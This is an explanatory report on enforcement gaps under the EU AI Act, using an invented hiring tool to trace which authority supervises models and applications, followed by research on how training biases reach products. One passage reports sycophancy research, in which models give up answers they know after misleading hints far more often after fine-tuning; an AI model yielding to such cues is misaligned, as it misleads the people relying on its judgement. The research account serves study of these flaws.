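# Enforcement gaps when AI models and AI applications are supervised by different authorities

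## Models, applications and the two levels of supervision

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since August 2024, splits the supervision of artificial intelligence between two levels of government. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which companies can build into many products. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules on most of those products. This split raises the question of which authority must act when a flaw in a general-purpose model harms people through a product used in one country.

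It is not obvious which authority should act, because the AI Office supervises the model that contains the flaw, while a national authority supervises the application that causes the harm. Each could reasonably think the case belongs to the other. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note for the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) calls this arrangement a "hybrid enforcement model" and contrasts it with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR's record of cross-border cases offers some evidence of how well shared supervision works.

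### Models, systems and the companies behind them

The AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems, although people say "ChatGPT" to mean both the chatbot and the model behind it. Under *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the Act, a model is an essential component of an AI system but does not become a system until someone adds further components, such as a user interface. An AI system is a working product that combines a model with an interface, instructions, data and tools. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives a more technical definition, in which the model consists of the trained parameters (the numbers set by training) and the architecture that uses them, and everything around the model belongs to the system.

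One model can be part of many systems. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT models, which run both OpenAI's own ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. A flaw in a model can therefore appear in products from companies that did not help train it. The same applies to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. The European Commission treats a typical agent as an AI system with a general-purpose model inside.

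In practice, the border between models and systems is less firm than the recital suggests. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 official and technical documents, and found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term and 43 of an AI model. Many definitions of a model describe it only by its place in a system. Sun and colleagues also cite the Italian data protection authority's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, imposed over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5, the model then behind the service. ChatGPT came back after OpenAI added disclosures for users. But the restriction applied to the service and the remedy did not extend to the model, so the data may well have stayed embedded in it.

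An organisation's duties under the Act depend on its role. A model provider develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market under its own name. A system provider does the same with an AI system, whether or not it made the model inside it. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as an employer or a hospital. The scope provisions also cover providers outside the EU, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company in California that sells its model in Europe therefore has the same basic duties as one in Paris.

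### An invented example

The following case is constructed; no real company or model stands behind it.

A Portuguese software firm builds a hiring tool that reads job applications and ranks them. It pays an American company for access to a general-purpose model and adds the screens, the instructions and the link to the employer's records. A Spanish employer buys the tool and uses it to draw up shortlists. A flaw the model acquired in training leads it to rank some applicants, such as those with a career break, below others who are no better qualified. The software firm did not choose this preference, and the employer cannot see it by looking at a shortlist.

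The American company is the model provider, the Portuguese firm is the system provider and the Spanish employer is the deployer. The AI Office supervises the American company's duties as a model provider. National authorities supervise the tool because the American and Portuguese companies are unrelated. If the American company had built and sold the same tool, the AI Office would have supervised that too.

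The Portuguese firm is very unlikely to become a model provider by adapting the model. Firms often fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on their own data. Under the European Commission's guidelines, as its *General FAQ* explains them, such a firm becomes the provider of a new model only if the extra training uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the level above which the Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk", a third is about 3.3 × 10^24. That is more than thirty times the 10^23 operations that the Commission uses as a rough marker for a general-purpose model. A maker of recruitment software will not use anywhere near that much. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its own enforcement on them, so responsibility for the model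 will nearly always stay with the company that first trained it.

### Why the law has two levels

The AI Act began as product safety law. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) describes how the Commission's proposal of April 2021 borrowed conformity assessment from that field. In a conformity assessment, a maker shows that a product meets the legal requirements. Under product safety law, national inspectors then look for dangerous goods already on the market. This approach depends on knowing what a product is for, and Meyers and colleagues trace how far the proposal relied on that assumption. The proposal regulated AI systems with an intended purpose, and that purpose largely decided how strictly the law would treat them. It banned a few practices, set heavy requirements for high-risk uses and transparency rules for some other systems, and added nothing further for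 the rest, which the Commission at the time put at 85 per cent of all systems. The proposal also kept product safety law's national supervision, since member states already had market surveillance authorities for machinery and other goods.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022 while the Act was still being negotiated, fitted this scheme badly. It had no single purpose, and other companies could build the model behind it into their own products. Lawmakers could still have kept to one set of rules. Meyers and colleagues point out that a model does nothing until someone builds it into a system, so the Act could have left all responsibility with the system provider, wherever the model came from. System providers objected that they could not answer for risks arising in a model they had not made, and model providers replied that they could not answer for risks that appeared only in someone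 else's product. Lawmakers did not want each side to be able to blame the other, and they thought some risks came from the models themselves, whatever the use. They were also wary of subjecting one model to different rules for each use.

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) attributes the new categories to a "ChatGPT frenzy" in both the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, and the Parliament. The dates make this doubtful for the Council. It adopted its position on 6 December 2022, according to its *General Approach on AI Act* (2022). That was within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and the EU does not legislate that quickly. The Council's category was also still a type of AI system, defined by its generally applicable functions, whereas the Parliament proposed to regulate the "foundation model", which is much closer to what became law. Negotiators reached a provisional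 deal in December 2023, with separate rules for general-purpose models and, in the end, a separate enforcer for them.

Giving model providers and system providers separate duties partly settled the dispute between companies over who is responsible for a defect. But a different authority enforces each set of duties, so the same dispute can now arise between supervisors. The Portuguese authority can regard the biased ranking as a defect of the American model, while the AI Office can regard it as a defect of the hiring tool.

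### Four kinds of enforcement gap

From here on, an enforcement gap means a harm that no authority remedies in reasonable time. Such a gap can arise in four ways, any of which could happen with the hiring tool.

- No duty: no rule obliges anyone to prevent or repair the flaw. The American company has documented its model as the Act requires, and no provision obliges it to check how the model ranks job applicants.
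- No competent authority: a duty exists, but no authority has the legal power to enforce it. Portugal has not appointed its authority, and the Spanish authority has no power over the Portuguese firm.
- No information: an authority has the power but cannot find out what it needs to know. The Spanish authority sees skewed shortlists and cannot tell whether the tool or the model is at fault.
- No action: an authority has both the power and the facts and does not use them. The AI Office knows of the flaw but spends its time on models that might help someone mount a cyberattack.

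All of these are plausible. On duty, lawmakers recognised that harmful bias can arise in models. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the European Union made the first substantive amendment to the Act. Their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) allows model providers to process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the change does not oblige providers to look for bias.

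Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities and a single point of contact each. In March 2026, Marcelin found contact points for eight of the 27 states on the Commission's list. An undated version of that list, in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, also has eight. Portugal's space is blank, and Spain's choice, its AI supervision agency, still awaits a final national decision. Both countries may have completed their designations since then.

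Whether the AI Office will act depends partly on staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which judged the Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Only legislation can close a gap caused by a missing duty, whereas more funding and different priorities may be enough to close one caused by inaction. A single case can involve several gaps. Where the AI Act leaves a gap, the rejected applicants may still have protection under data protection law, which continues to apply alongside the Act.

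### Two levels, two starting dates

The Act's rules take effect in stages. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* and, for the new bans of December 2026, from Orrick. A use or product is "high-risk" if the Act lists it for strict requirements, including risk management, record-keeping, good data and human oversight.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
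| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers, for models new to the market |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties; transparency rules for systems; enforcement of the bans |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on systems that produce intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
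| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Enforcement against model providers and the high-risk rules for listed uses were both originally due to begin on 2 August 2026. The amendment of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules by sixteen months and kept the original date for the rest. The European Parliament and Council's reasons included late technical standards and the delay in setting up national authorities, so the gap between the two levels exists partly because the application level was not ready. While the amendment was still under negotiation, Lawfare observed that the delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over models.

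Those powers are considerable on paper. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office can demand information, get access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce risks, fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model restricted or withdrawn, though it prefers to begin with technical talks. National authorities have fewer rules to enforce for now. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), since August 2026 they can enforce the bans and the transparency rules against systems. Neither is aimed at a biased ranking of job applicants. An authority may also intervene against a system that poses a risk, but until the high-risk requirements apply, it has far fewer requirements to assess the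 tool against.

Suppose the flaw in the hiring tool comes to light in December 2026. If the model reached the European market on or after 2 August 2025, the AI Office can ask the American company for its documentation. If the model is older, the company has until August 2027 to comply. The Portuguese firm has no high-risk duties before December 2027. With an older model, neither company yet has to meet the Act's main requirements for its part of the product, so neither level of supervision has much to enforce, even if every authority is in place and willing to act.

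The wait could be much longer for the tool itself. On Orrick's reading of the amended Act, high-risk systems for listed uses that are on the market before 2 December 2027 come under the new requirements only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. (The Commission's FAQ still gives the earlier cut-off of August 2026.) According to the amendment's recitals, even new copies of an older type of system keep the exemption as long as the design stays the same. A Portuguese firm that starts selling its tool in 2026 and leaves the design alone could therefore go on selling it to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Model providers replace their models often, and the recital on older systems does not settle whether putting a new model in a hiring tool counts as a change of design.

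## Which authority supervises which AI product

Under the AI Act, whether the AI Office or a national authority deals with a flawed hiring tool depends mainly on who made the tool and who made the model inside it. Article 88 covers models, Article 75 covers the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, and Article 74 covers the national authorities that supervise the rest.

Lawmakers rewrote much of Article 75 in July 2026, and the AI Office's new powers over AI systems took effect on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. Earlier commentary can therefore mislead. The 2024 version covered systems whose model came from the same provider, but not systems whose model came from a sister company or systems inside large platforms. The European Commission's FAQ describes the November 2025 proposal as centralising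 oversight of "AI systems built on general-purpose AI models", which would include the Portuguese firm's tool, but neither the proposal nor the final law went that far. The Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of answers for national delegates, explains that national authorities would still supervise systems built on another company's model.

### The rule as a series of questions

For any suspected breach, the current rules amount to five questions.

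1. Does the duty belong to a model provider, as a model provider? If so, the AI Office enforces it.
2. Is the suspect an EU institution or agency? If so, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, is the competent authority.
3. Is the suspect an outside deployer, with no corporate tie to the system's provider? If so, a national authority supervises it.
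4. Is the system a very large online platform or search engine, or part of one? If so, the AI Office supervises the provider.
5. Did one company or corporate group develop both the system and the general-purpose model inside it? If so, the AI Office supervises the provider, unless an exception applies. If not, national authorities do.

The AI Office has exclusive competence over the providers it supervises, so a national authority that suspects a breach by one of them can ask the Office to investigate but cannot run the case itself.

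### Duties that belong to the model

Article 88 is the simplest of the three, and the 2026 amendment did not change it. Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, the Commission has exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, and must entrust this work to the AI Office. This is true for every version of the hiring tool.

A national authority may still examine how the model behaves inside a product. The European Commission explained this in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026), when asked about regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI products under an authority's supervision. A national sandbox can cover the model's behaviour as part of a system, because bias and robustness often depend on the model, but it should not extend to whether the model complies with the Act's rules for models. The answer concerned sandboxes, not investigations,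 but Article 88 supports the same distinction for both. The Portuguese authority could therefore establish that the model marks down applicants with career breaks, but it would have no power to decide whether the American company had breached a model provider's duty.

### Systems from the company that made the model

The AI Office also supervises some finished products. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 75*, it is exclusively competent for systems that use a general-purpose model when the same provider, or providers in the same "undertaking" (roughly, a corporate group), developed both the model and the system. The AI Office would therefore supervise a hiring tool built by the American company's Irish subsidiary.

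In the amendment's recitals, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union justified this by citing the reach of such systems and the need to keep their supervision consistent with that of models. The Commission also expected to save staff. It told national delegates in December 2025 that its proposed new role would require 53 additional full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill internally. It estimated that the member states would need a total of 117 posts to do the same work. Both of the Commission's figures relate to the proposal, not to the final list of exceptions.

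This part of the rule applies only to general-purpose models. Suppose the American company trained another model that could only score job applications. National authorities would supervise a tool built on that model, even though the same company had made both.

For some high-risk systems, the Act requires an outside body to check the product before it goes on sale. If the AI Office supervises the system, it is responsible for this check and must have notified bodies, which are approved testing organisations, carry it out. Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, these checks currently apply only to biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and not to others, such as hiring tools.

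### Large platforms and search engines

The AI Office also supervises some systems because of where they run. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission designates the biggest services as very large online platforms or search engines and supervises their main duties itself. The AI Office now has exclusive authority over any AI system that is such a service or is integrated into one, regardless of who made the model or whether it is general-purpose. If a designated professional network builds the Portuguese firm's tool into its recruitment pages, the firm comes under the AI Office even if the tool's code stays the same.

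The AI Office can supervise deployers only when they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group. A platform that merely uses an unrelated firm's AI tool would therefore remain under a national authority for its duties as a deployer, while the Commission supervised it under the Digital Services Act. This split fits poorly with the amendment's stated aim of coherent supervision. A platform that marketed the tool under its own name would probably avoid the split by becoming a provider.

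The Commission will also have to coordinate two of its own teams. Under the recitals, assessment of an AI system in a platform starts with the platform's risk assessment, risk reduction and audit under the Digital Services Act, although the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. Officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so the Commission could hold evidence of a biased ranking that it cannot use in an AI Act case.

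Article 75 does not specify how closely a system must be connected to a platform to count as "integrated" into it. A ranking tool on the network's own pages clearly qualifies, but a separate product that imports candidates' profiles from the network may not.

### The exceptions

National authorities still supervise some systems even when one company made both the model and the system. Governments wanted these four exceptions for sectors that already have specialised supervisors.

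- Regulated products: systems related to products under the EU safety laws in Annex I of the Act, such as medical devices and machinery.
- Critical infrastructure: systems in point 2 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as safety software for an electricity supply.
- Police, border and financial bodies: systems that these bodies themselves provide.
- Administration of justice: systems that help courts assess facts or apply the law, under point 8 of Annex III.

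Most of these exceptions depend on what the system is for. If the American company makes a tool for judges, national authorities supervise that tool. Point 8 also includes systems for influencing elections, but the exception covers only the administration of justice, so the AI Office still supervises a model company's election tools.

The exception for police, border and financial bodies depends instead on who provides the system, so it is much narrower than it looks. When the American company sells a police force a tool for analysing evidence, the company is the provider, so the AI Office supervises it. The exception would matter only if the police built a system on their own general-purpose model.

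The exception also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It applies to all three kinds of body "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)", but that paragraph, as given in the European Commission's *Article 74*, covers only financial institutions. The rules for police and border systems are in Article 74(8). Read literally, the exception would never apply to a police force or a border authority. It makes more sense to read the condition as limiting only financial institutions, because otherwise lawmakers would have had no reason to name the other bodies.

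For regulated products, the exception keeps supervision with authorities that know the product, but how much of the AI Act those authorities apply is changing. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. In January 2026, the Commission told delegates that it had proposed the same move for medical devices.

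None of the exceptions applies to platforms. The AI Office would therefore supervise the provider of a bank's credit tool on a very large platform, even though a financial supervisor would oversee the same tool on the bank's own website.

### Organisations that only use a system

When a Spanish employer buys the American company's own hiring tool, the AI Office supervises the company, and a Spanish authority supervises the employer's use of the tool, including whether competent staff oversee it. If the shortlists are unfair, the Spanish authority can examine what the employer did but has no power over the company, while the AI Office can examine what the company did but has no power over the employer.

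The Act has a special rule for general-purpose systems, such as chatbots, that people can use directly for a high-risk purpose, for example when an employer pastes job applications into a chatbot and asks it to rank them. If national authorities have sufficient reason to think such a system breaks the rules, they must cooperate with the AI Office in evaluating it. Chatbots from companies that did not make the underlying model remain under national supervision.

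### The hiring tool and its variants

The table shows which authority supervises the hiring tool and some related products once the high-risk rules apply. It assumes that the American company's model is general-purpose. "National authority" means the ordinary market surveillance authority unless the table names another.

| Product | Who supervises its provider | Who supervises the organisation using it |
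|---|---|---|
| Portuguese firm builds a hiring tool on the American company's model; Spanish employer uses it | National authority | Spanish authority |
| American company sells its own hiring tool to the Spanish employer | AI Office | Spanish authority |
| American company's subsidiary builds and sells the tool | AI Office | Spanish authority |
| American company uses its own tool to hire its European staff | AI Office | AI Office |
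| Portuguese firm's tool is part of a very large platform; Spanish employer uses it there | AI Office | Spanish authority |
| Bank builds a credit tool on the American company's model | National financial supervisor | National financial supervisor |
| American company sells a credit tool to a bank | AI Office | National financial supervisor |
| American company sells a tool for judges to a court | National data protection authority or equivalent | National data protection authority or equivalent |
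| American company sells an evidence tool to a police force | AI Office | National data protection authority or equivalent |
| American company sells an AI system as part of a medical device | National medical device authority | National medical device authority |
| EU agency builds its own hiring tool on the American company's model | European Data Protection Supervisor | European Data Protection Supervisor |

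Every row has a competent authority for both the provider and the user, so the rule itself rarely leaves a product with no supervisor. A gap would arise if a member state had not appointed its authority, or if the facts of a case did not fit one row. The more common problem is that several authorities are competent for different parts of the same failure. When the American company sells a credit tool to a bank, for example, the AI Office supervises the company and a financial supervisor oversees the bank, but neither authority can deal with both.

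The bank that builds its own tool stays under national supervision because an unrelated company made the model. The exception for financial institutions would matter only if the bank's group had developed its own general-purpose model.

### Which national body, and which country

Once a case is national, Article 74 determines which kind of body handles it. The authority that already checks a regulated product normally also supervises high-risk AI systems in that product. The financial supervisor handles high-risk systems that financial institutions provide or use, but only if the system is directly connected with a financial service. It therefore supervises a bank's credit tool, but the bank's hiring tool falls to the ordinary authority. Member states may choose a different body for either group if they ensure coordination.

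Member states have less choice over who supervises the systems listed for law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and democratic processes. They must assign these to their data protection authority or to a body that meets the same conditions, and supervision must not interfere with judges' independence. The Commission told delegates in December 2025 that such independence requirements do not bind the AI Office, which has the powers of a market surveillance authority but is not one. So when a model company sells tools to the police, the Commission's AI Office supervises the company, while an independent authority supervises the police force that uses them.

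Many of these assignments have no practical effect yet. According to the Commission's answers to delegates, no system legally counts as high-risk until the Act's classification rules apply. For hiring, credit and court tools, those rules have been delayed until December 2027. The special assignments to financial and data protection authorities cover high-risk systems, so they don't apply to any system until then.

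Under the EU's general market surveillance rules, which apply to AI systems, each national authority polices the products available in its own territory. Article 75 likewise requires the AI Office to notify the authority "competent for that market" before it restricts or recalls a system in a country. If the Portuguese firm sells its tool in Portugal and Spain, the authorities of both countries may examine it, each for its own market. The Spanish authority also supervises the Spanish employer, but it would need Portuguese help to carry out an inspection in Portugal, where the firm's staff and records are.

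Neither Article 74 nor Article 75 creates a lead authority for such cases. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, by contrast, the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads a cross-border case for all the countries affected. Under the AI Act, the Spanish authority can protect its own market without waiting for a Portuguese draft decision, but it cannot count on the Portuguese authority to investigate on behalf of the other countries.

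The closest arrangement to joint leadership is a joint investigation. National authorities and the Commission may propose one for categories of high-risk system that present a serious risk in two or more member states, and the AI Office must help coordinate it. Article 74 does not require any authority to accept the proposal. Because the procedure covers only high-risk systems, it cannot be used for hiring tools before December 2027.

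When the AI Office is in charge, it must send the authority in the provider's home country a copy of any request for information and inform that authority before an inspection. If the provider has no EU office, its home country is the one where its legal representative is. These steps give the home authority no control over the case.

### Retraining and the one-third threshold

Applying the rule depends on knowing who developed the model, what the system is for and which companies belong to the same group, and each of these can be in doubt.

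If the Portuguese firm became a model provider, its tool would contain a model and a system from the same provider. On the natural reading of Article 75, the AI Office, rather than national authorities, would then supervise the tool. The Commission's threshold for becoming a model provider is a third of the computation used to train the original model. A hiring firm that adapts one of the most advanced models could not realistically reach it, but a specialist firm that heavily retrains a small model conceivably could. For a model trained with 10^23 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^22, a hundredth of the threshold for a model trained with 10^25.

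Even then, the result would be uncertain. The guidelines cover who counts as a model provider, but the test in Article 75 is whether the same provider "developed" the model and the system. A firm that retrained someone else's model developed it only in part. The European Commission says it will have to assess each case individually. The firm's new duties as a model provider would also be limited to documenting its changes and the new training data. The original company would remain responsible for the model it had released, so the AI Office would supervise both companies as model providers, as well as the hiring tool.

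### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Downloading such a model does not make the Portuguese firm its developer, so national authorities would supervise a hiring tool built on it. It is less clear whether anyone answers to the AI Office for the model itself.

A developer might release its model only outside Europe, and another company might build it into a hiring tool that reaches the EU market. The site artificialintelligenceact.eu says only that the Act could apply to such a developer. If the Act does not apply, a national authority supervises the hiring tool, but the AI Office has no model provider to pursue.

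Even a developer clearly covered by the Act may have few duties. Providers of free and open-source models need not keep technical documentation for authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. These exemptions apply only if the licence allows free use and modification, the parameters are public and the model is not monetised. They do not cover models with systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore have full authority over a smaller open model but no representative in the EU to contact and no technical documentation to request.

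### AI agents

Software agents make it harder to say what a system is for, and the Commission describes its thinking on them as preliminary. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a legal agent that analyses leasing contracts. In a lawsuit, the same agent may do something close to evaluating evidence for a judge. If the model company sells the agent for office work, the AI Office supervises the company. But if the agent, even unchanged, falls within the Act's category for the administration of justice, the exception applies and a national authority takes over.

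This uncertainty extends beyond agents. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study by the appliedAI Initiative in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of 106 uses of AI under the Act's risk categories. The study predates the Act's final text, so the share may be different now. But the exceptions for infrastructure and justice refer to the same list of high-risk uses, so doubt about whether a use is on the list also makes it unclear which authority is competent.

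Agents also combine parts from different companies. A harmful action may result from the model, an outside tool the agent calls, or the permissions a customer gave the agent, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that investigators may struggle to find a single point of failure. Article 75 has no test for deciding who supervises an agent that sends some tasks to its maker's own model and others to a competitor's. One could argue that the AI Office does because the agent's maker developed one of the models, or that national authorities do because the maker did not develop them all. Gardhouse and colleagues also find it unclear how the AI Office divides work on agents between its unit for regulation and compliance and its unit for AI safety.

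### Changes of ownership

Because the rule depends on corporate ties, a takeover can change a product's supervisor. If the American company buys the Portuguese firm, supervision of the hiring tool passes from national authorities to the AI Office when the deal closes. If the company later sells the firm, supervision returns to the national authorities. Joint ventures and large minority stakes leave more room than full takeovers for argument about whether two companies form one undertaking.

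Companies may be able to achieve a similar result by contract. Suppose the American company develops the tool, but a Spanish recruitment company sells it under its own name. The Spanish company would normally be the system's provider and has no corporate tie to the model's maker, which points to national supervision. But the American company developed both the model and the system in the everyday sense of "developed", and the AI Office could cite that to claim the case.

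A takeover during an investigation would be more disruptive. The Portuguese authority might have spent a year collecting evidence when the American company bought the firm. Only the AI Office would then be competent to supervise the tool's provider, and Article 75 contains no rule on who finishes an open case.

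## How a flaw in a model becomes a failure in use, and whose duty it breaches

Even an authority with clear competence over a case has to show that a company broke a rule. In the hiring case, the authority would need to find out why the tool ranks applicants with career breaks lower, and then which company, if any, had a duty to prevent this. The American company, the Portuguese firm and the Spanish employer all influence the shortlist.

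### From training data to shortlist

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text. If that text often mentions career breaks alongside unreliability, the model learns the association along with grammar and facts. Its developer then post-trains it, usually with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then with rewards for better ones. Post-training can weaken an association, leave it unchanged or create a new one.

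The Portuguese firm builds the rest of the tool. It might fine-tune the model on past hiring decisions, which reflect the recruiters' own prejudices. It also writes the system instructions, the standing text the model receives with every application. A phrase such as "favour a steady work record" could lead the model to mark down career breaks. The tool may also retrieve documents, such as profiles of the employer's best staff, and call other software, such as a program that extracts dates from CVs and treats a gap as missing data. The model scores each application, the tool ranks the applications by score, and the recruiter interviews the people at the top.

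An investigator who has only the finished tool can test some of these points much better than others.

| Point in the path | Who controls it | What an outsider can test | What takes a company's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Model provider | Almost nothing, unless the data are public | Searching the data for the association |
| Post-training | Model provider | Little, unless the provider has released earlier versions | Comparing the model before and after each stage |
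| Fine-tuning for the product | System provider | The tool against the original model, if the model is on general sale | Reading the fine-tuning data |
| System instructions | System provider | Only their effects | Reading and changing them |
| Retrieved documents | System provider and employer | Different documents with the same application | Records of what the tool retrieved |
| Other software | System provider or its suppliers | The same CV in different formats | Records of each call and reply |
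| Ranking | System provider and employer | Pairs of applications that differ in one detail | Past applications and rankings |

The best outside test of a hiring tool is to submit paired applications. If two CVs differ only in a career break and the tool repeatedly scores one lower, the investigator has proof of unequal treatment but doesn't know the cause. To find it, the investigator has to change one part at a time, first running the firm's instructions on another company's model, then running the original model with neutral instructions. If the gap in scores disappears with the other model but persists with neutral instructions, the original model is the likely source. If the gap appears only when the original model runs with the firm's instructions, both contribute.

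### Flaws that survive adaptation

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran this kind of swap on the models themselves in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned each of two pre-trained models on each of two datasets, three times per combination, and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the question pulls the answer towards it. Models that shared a pre-trained model had more similar biases than models that shared fine-tuning data. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how cleanly the models fall into groups, grouping by pre-trained model scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so the groups overlapped considerably, but the same pattern appeared in a second pair of models that other people had fine-tuned.

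Models seem to pick up social stereotypes early in training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 saved copies of models from different points in training, using pairs of sentences, one fitting a stereotype and the other contradicting it. In a model with one billion parameters, the bias towards stereotypes rose most steeply in the first 7 per cent or so of pre-training, then stayed broadly stable, including through post-training. The bias was also stronger for words that often occurred together in the training text.

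To see where in the network a stereotype arises, Yahia and colleagues used a method called causal tracing. They ran each sentence through the model three times. The "clean" run recorded the model's internal activity. The "corrupted" run added noise to the words that name the group, which disrupted the cue. The "restored" run kept the noise but put the clean activity back at one point in the network. They scored each point by how much of the original leaning came back:

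effect = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The score runs from 0, where restoring this point brings back none of the leaning, to 1, where it brings back all of it. The researchers also transplanted activity between the pre-trained and post-trained versions of the same model, and concluded that post-training largely preserved the pattern. An investigator needs access to the model's internals to do any of this, so causal tracing of a closed model that customers reach only over the internet is impossible without the American company's cooperation.

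Even an authority with a model's full training data might never find the text responsible for a flaw. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied a harmless kind of bias, the habit of giving one answer when many would do. Asked 30 times for a random popular butterfly, one open model answered "monarch" every time, and it did so in 93 per cent of 30 reworded scenarios. They call a habit "deep" if it survives rewording. When they searched the public fine-tuning data for the source of each habit, they could trace only a small fraction to a particular example. The rest probably come from patterns spread over many examples.

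Vo and colleagues also tried two repairs that a system provider might use. Deep habits affected 10.8 per cent of the 4,442 questions at the start. Rewriting the system instructions cut that to 9.2 per cent, while further fine-tuning on only 60 questions cut it to 6.3 per cent and barely affected the model's general performance. They conclude that deep habits are harder to remove than shallow ones, but their figures support this better for instructions than for fine-tuning, which removed about two-fifths of each kind. A firm that can fine-tune a model can therefore substantially reduce deep habits, though getting a model to pick butterflies more evenly is easier than getting it to rank people fairly.

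The evidence is less encouraging for the many firms that only write instructions. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, asking which person the pronoun meant. Each model's gender bias across 40 occupations before task instructions were added had a correlation of at least 0.94 with its bias afterwards. The size of the bias was less stable. It fell by more than half in the largest Llama model, from 22 to 10 per cent, but hardly changed in Falcon. None of the instructions meant to remove bias worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

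Sivakumar and colleagues report that earlier studies, by contrast, mostly found little connection between a model's biases before and after fine-tuning. Most of those studies tested an older kind of model, which fills in missing words, and they often used different measures before and after, so they are weak evidence about a modern hiring tool. But they are a reason not to assume that every flaw in a model reaches the product.

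### Flaws from post-training, and flaws with two causes

Bias can come from post-training as well as pre-training. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten families of models on invented job applications in 76 occupations. The models chose one of two candidates for an interview, and the researchers varied the name and graduation year on one CV to suggest race, sex and age. Post-trained models were 3.6 percentage points less likely than their pre-trained versions to pick the older candidate. In the one family whose intermediate versions the researchers examined, this change came from supervised fine-tuning, the same stage that most improved the model's ability to judge qualifications.

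Other flaws hardly appear before post-training. For example, a model may know an answer but give it up when the question contains a misleading hint. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that this happened in 5.3 per cent of cases before supervised fine-tuning and 57.7 per cent after it.

Legally, it matters little which of these stages is at fault, because the model provider controls both. Cases are harder when the system provider also contributes to the failure. Suppose the hiring tool shows the model a recruiter's first impression before asking for a score. The model's tendency to follow hints comes from the American company, and the hint comes from the Portuguese firm's design. The score might be fair if either were removed.

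Fine-tuning for a product can produce similar mixtures. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) describes Bengali language models in which different fine-tuning datasets pushed the same pre-trained model towards favouring different religious groups. One dataset also pushed two pre-trained models in opposite directions, one towards Indian identities and the other towards Bangladeshi ones. In such a case, each company can truthfully show that its part behaves differently in other combinations.

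### The same errors in different products

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the "component sharing hypothesis", under which the same people are more likely to lose out everywhere when many organisations use the same model or models trained on the same data.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models both erred, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average across 71 models, compared with a third of the time by chance. For two Llama models, one apparently built on a close relative of the other, the figure was 97 per cent. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

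They then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview (0.75 to the power of 20). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 per cent got none. If all 20 used the same model in the same way, they would all reject the same three-quarters of applicants.

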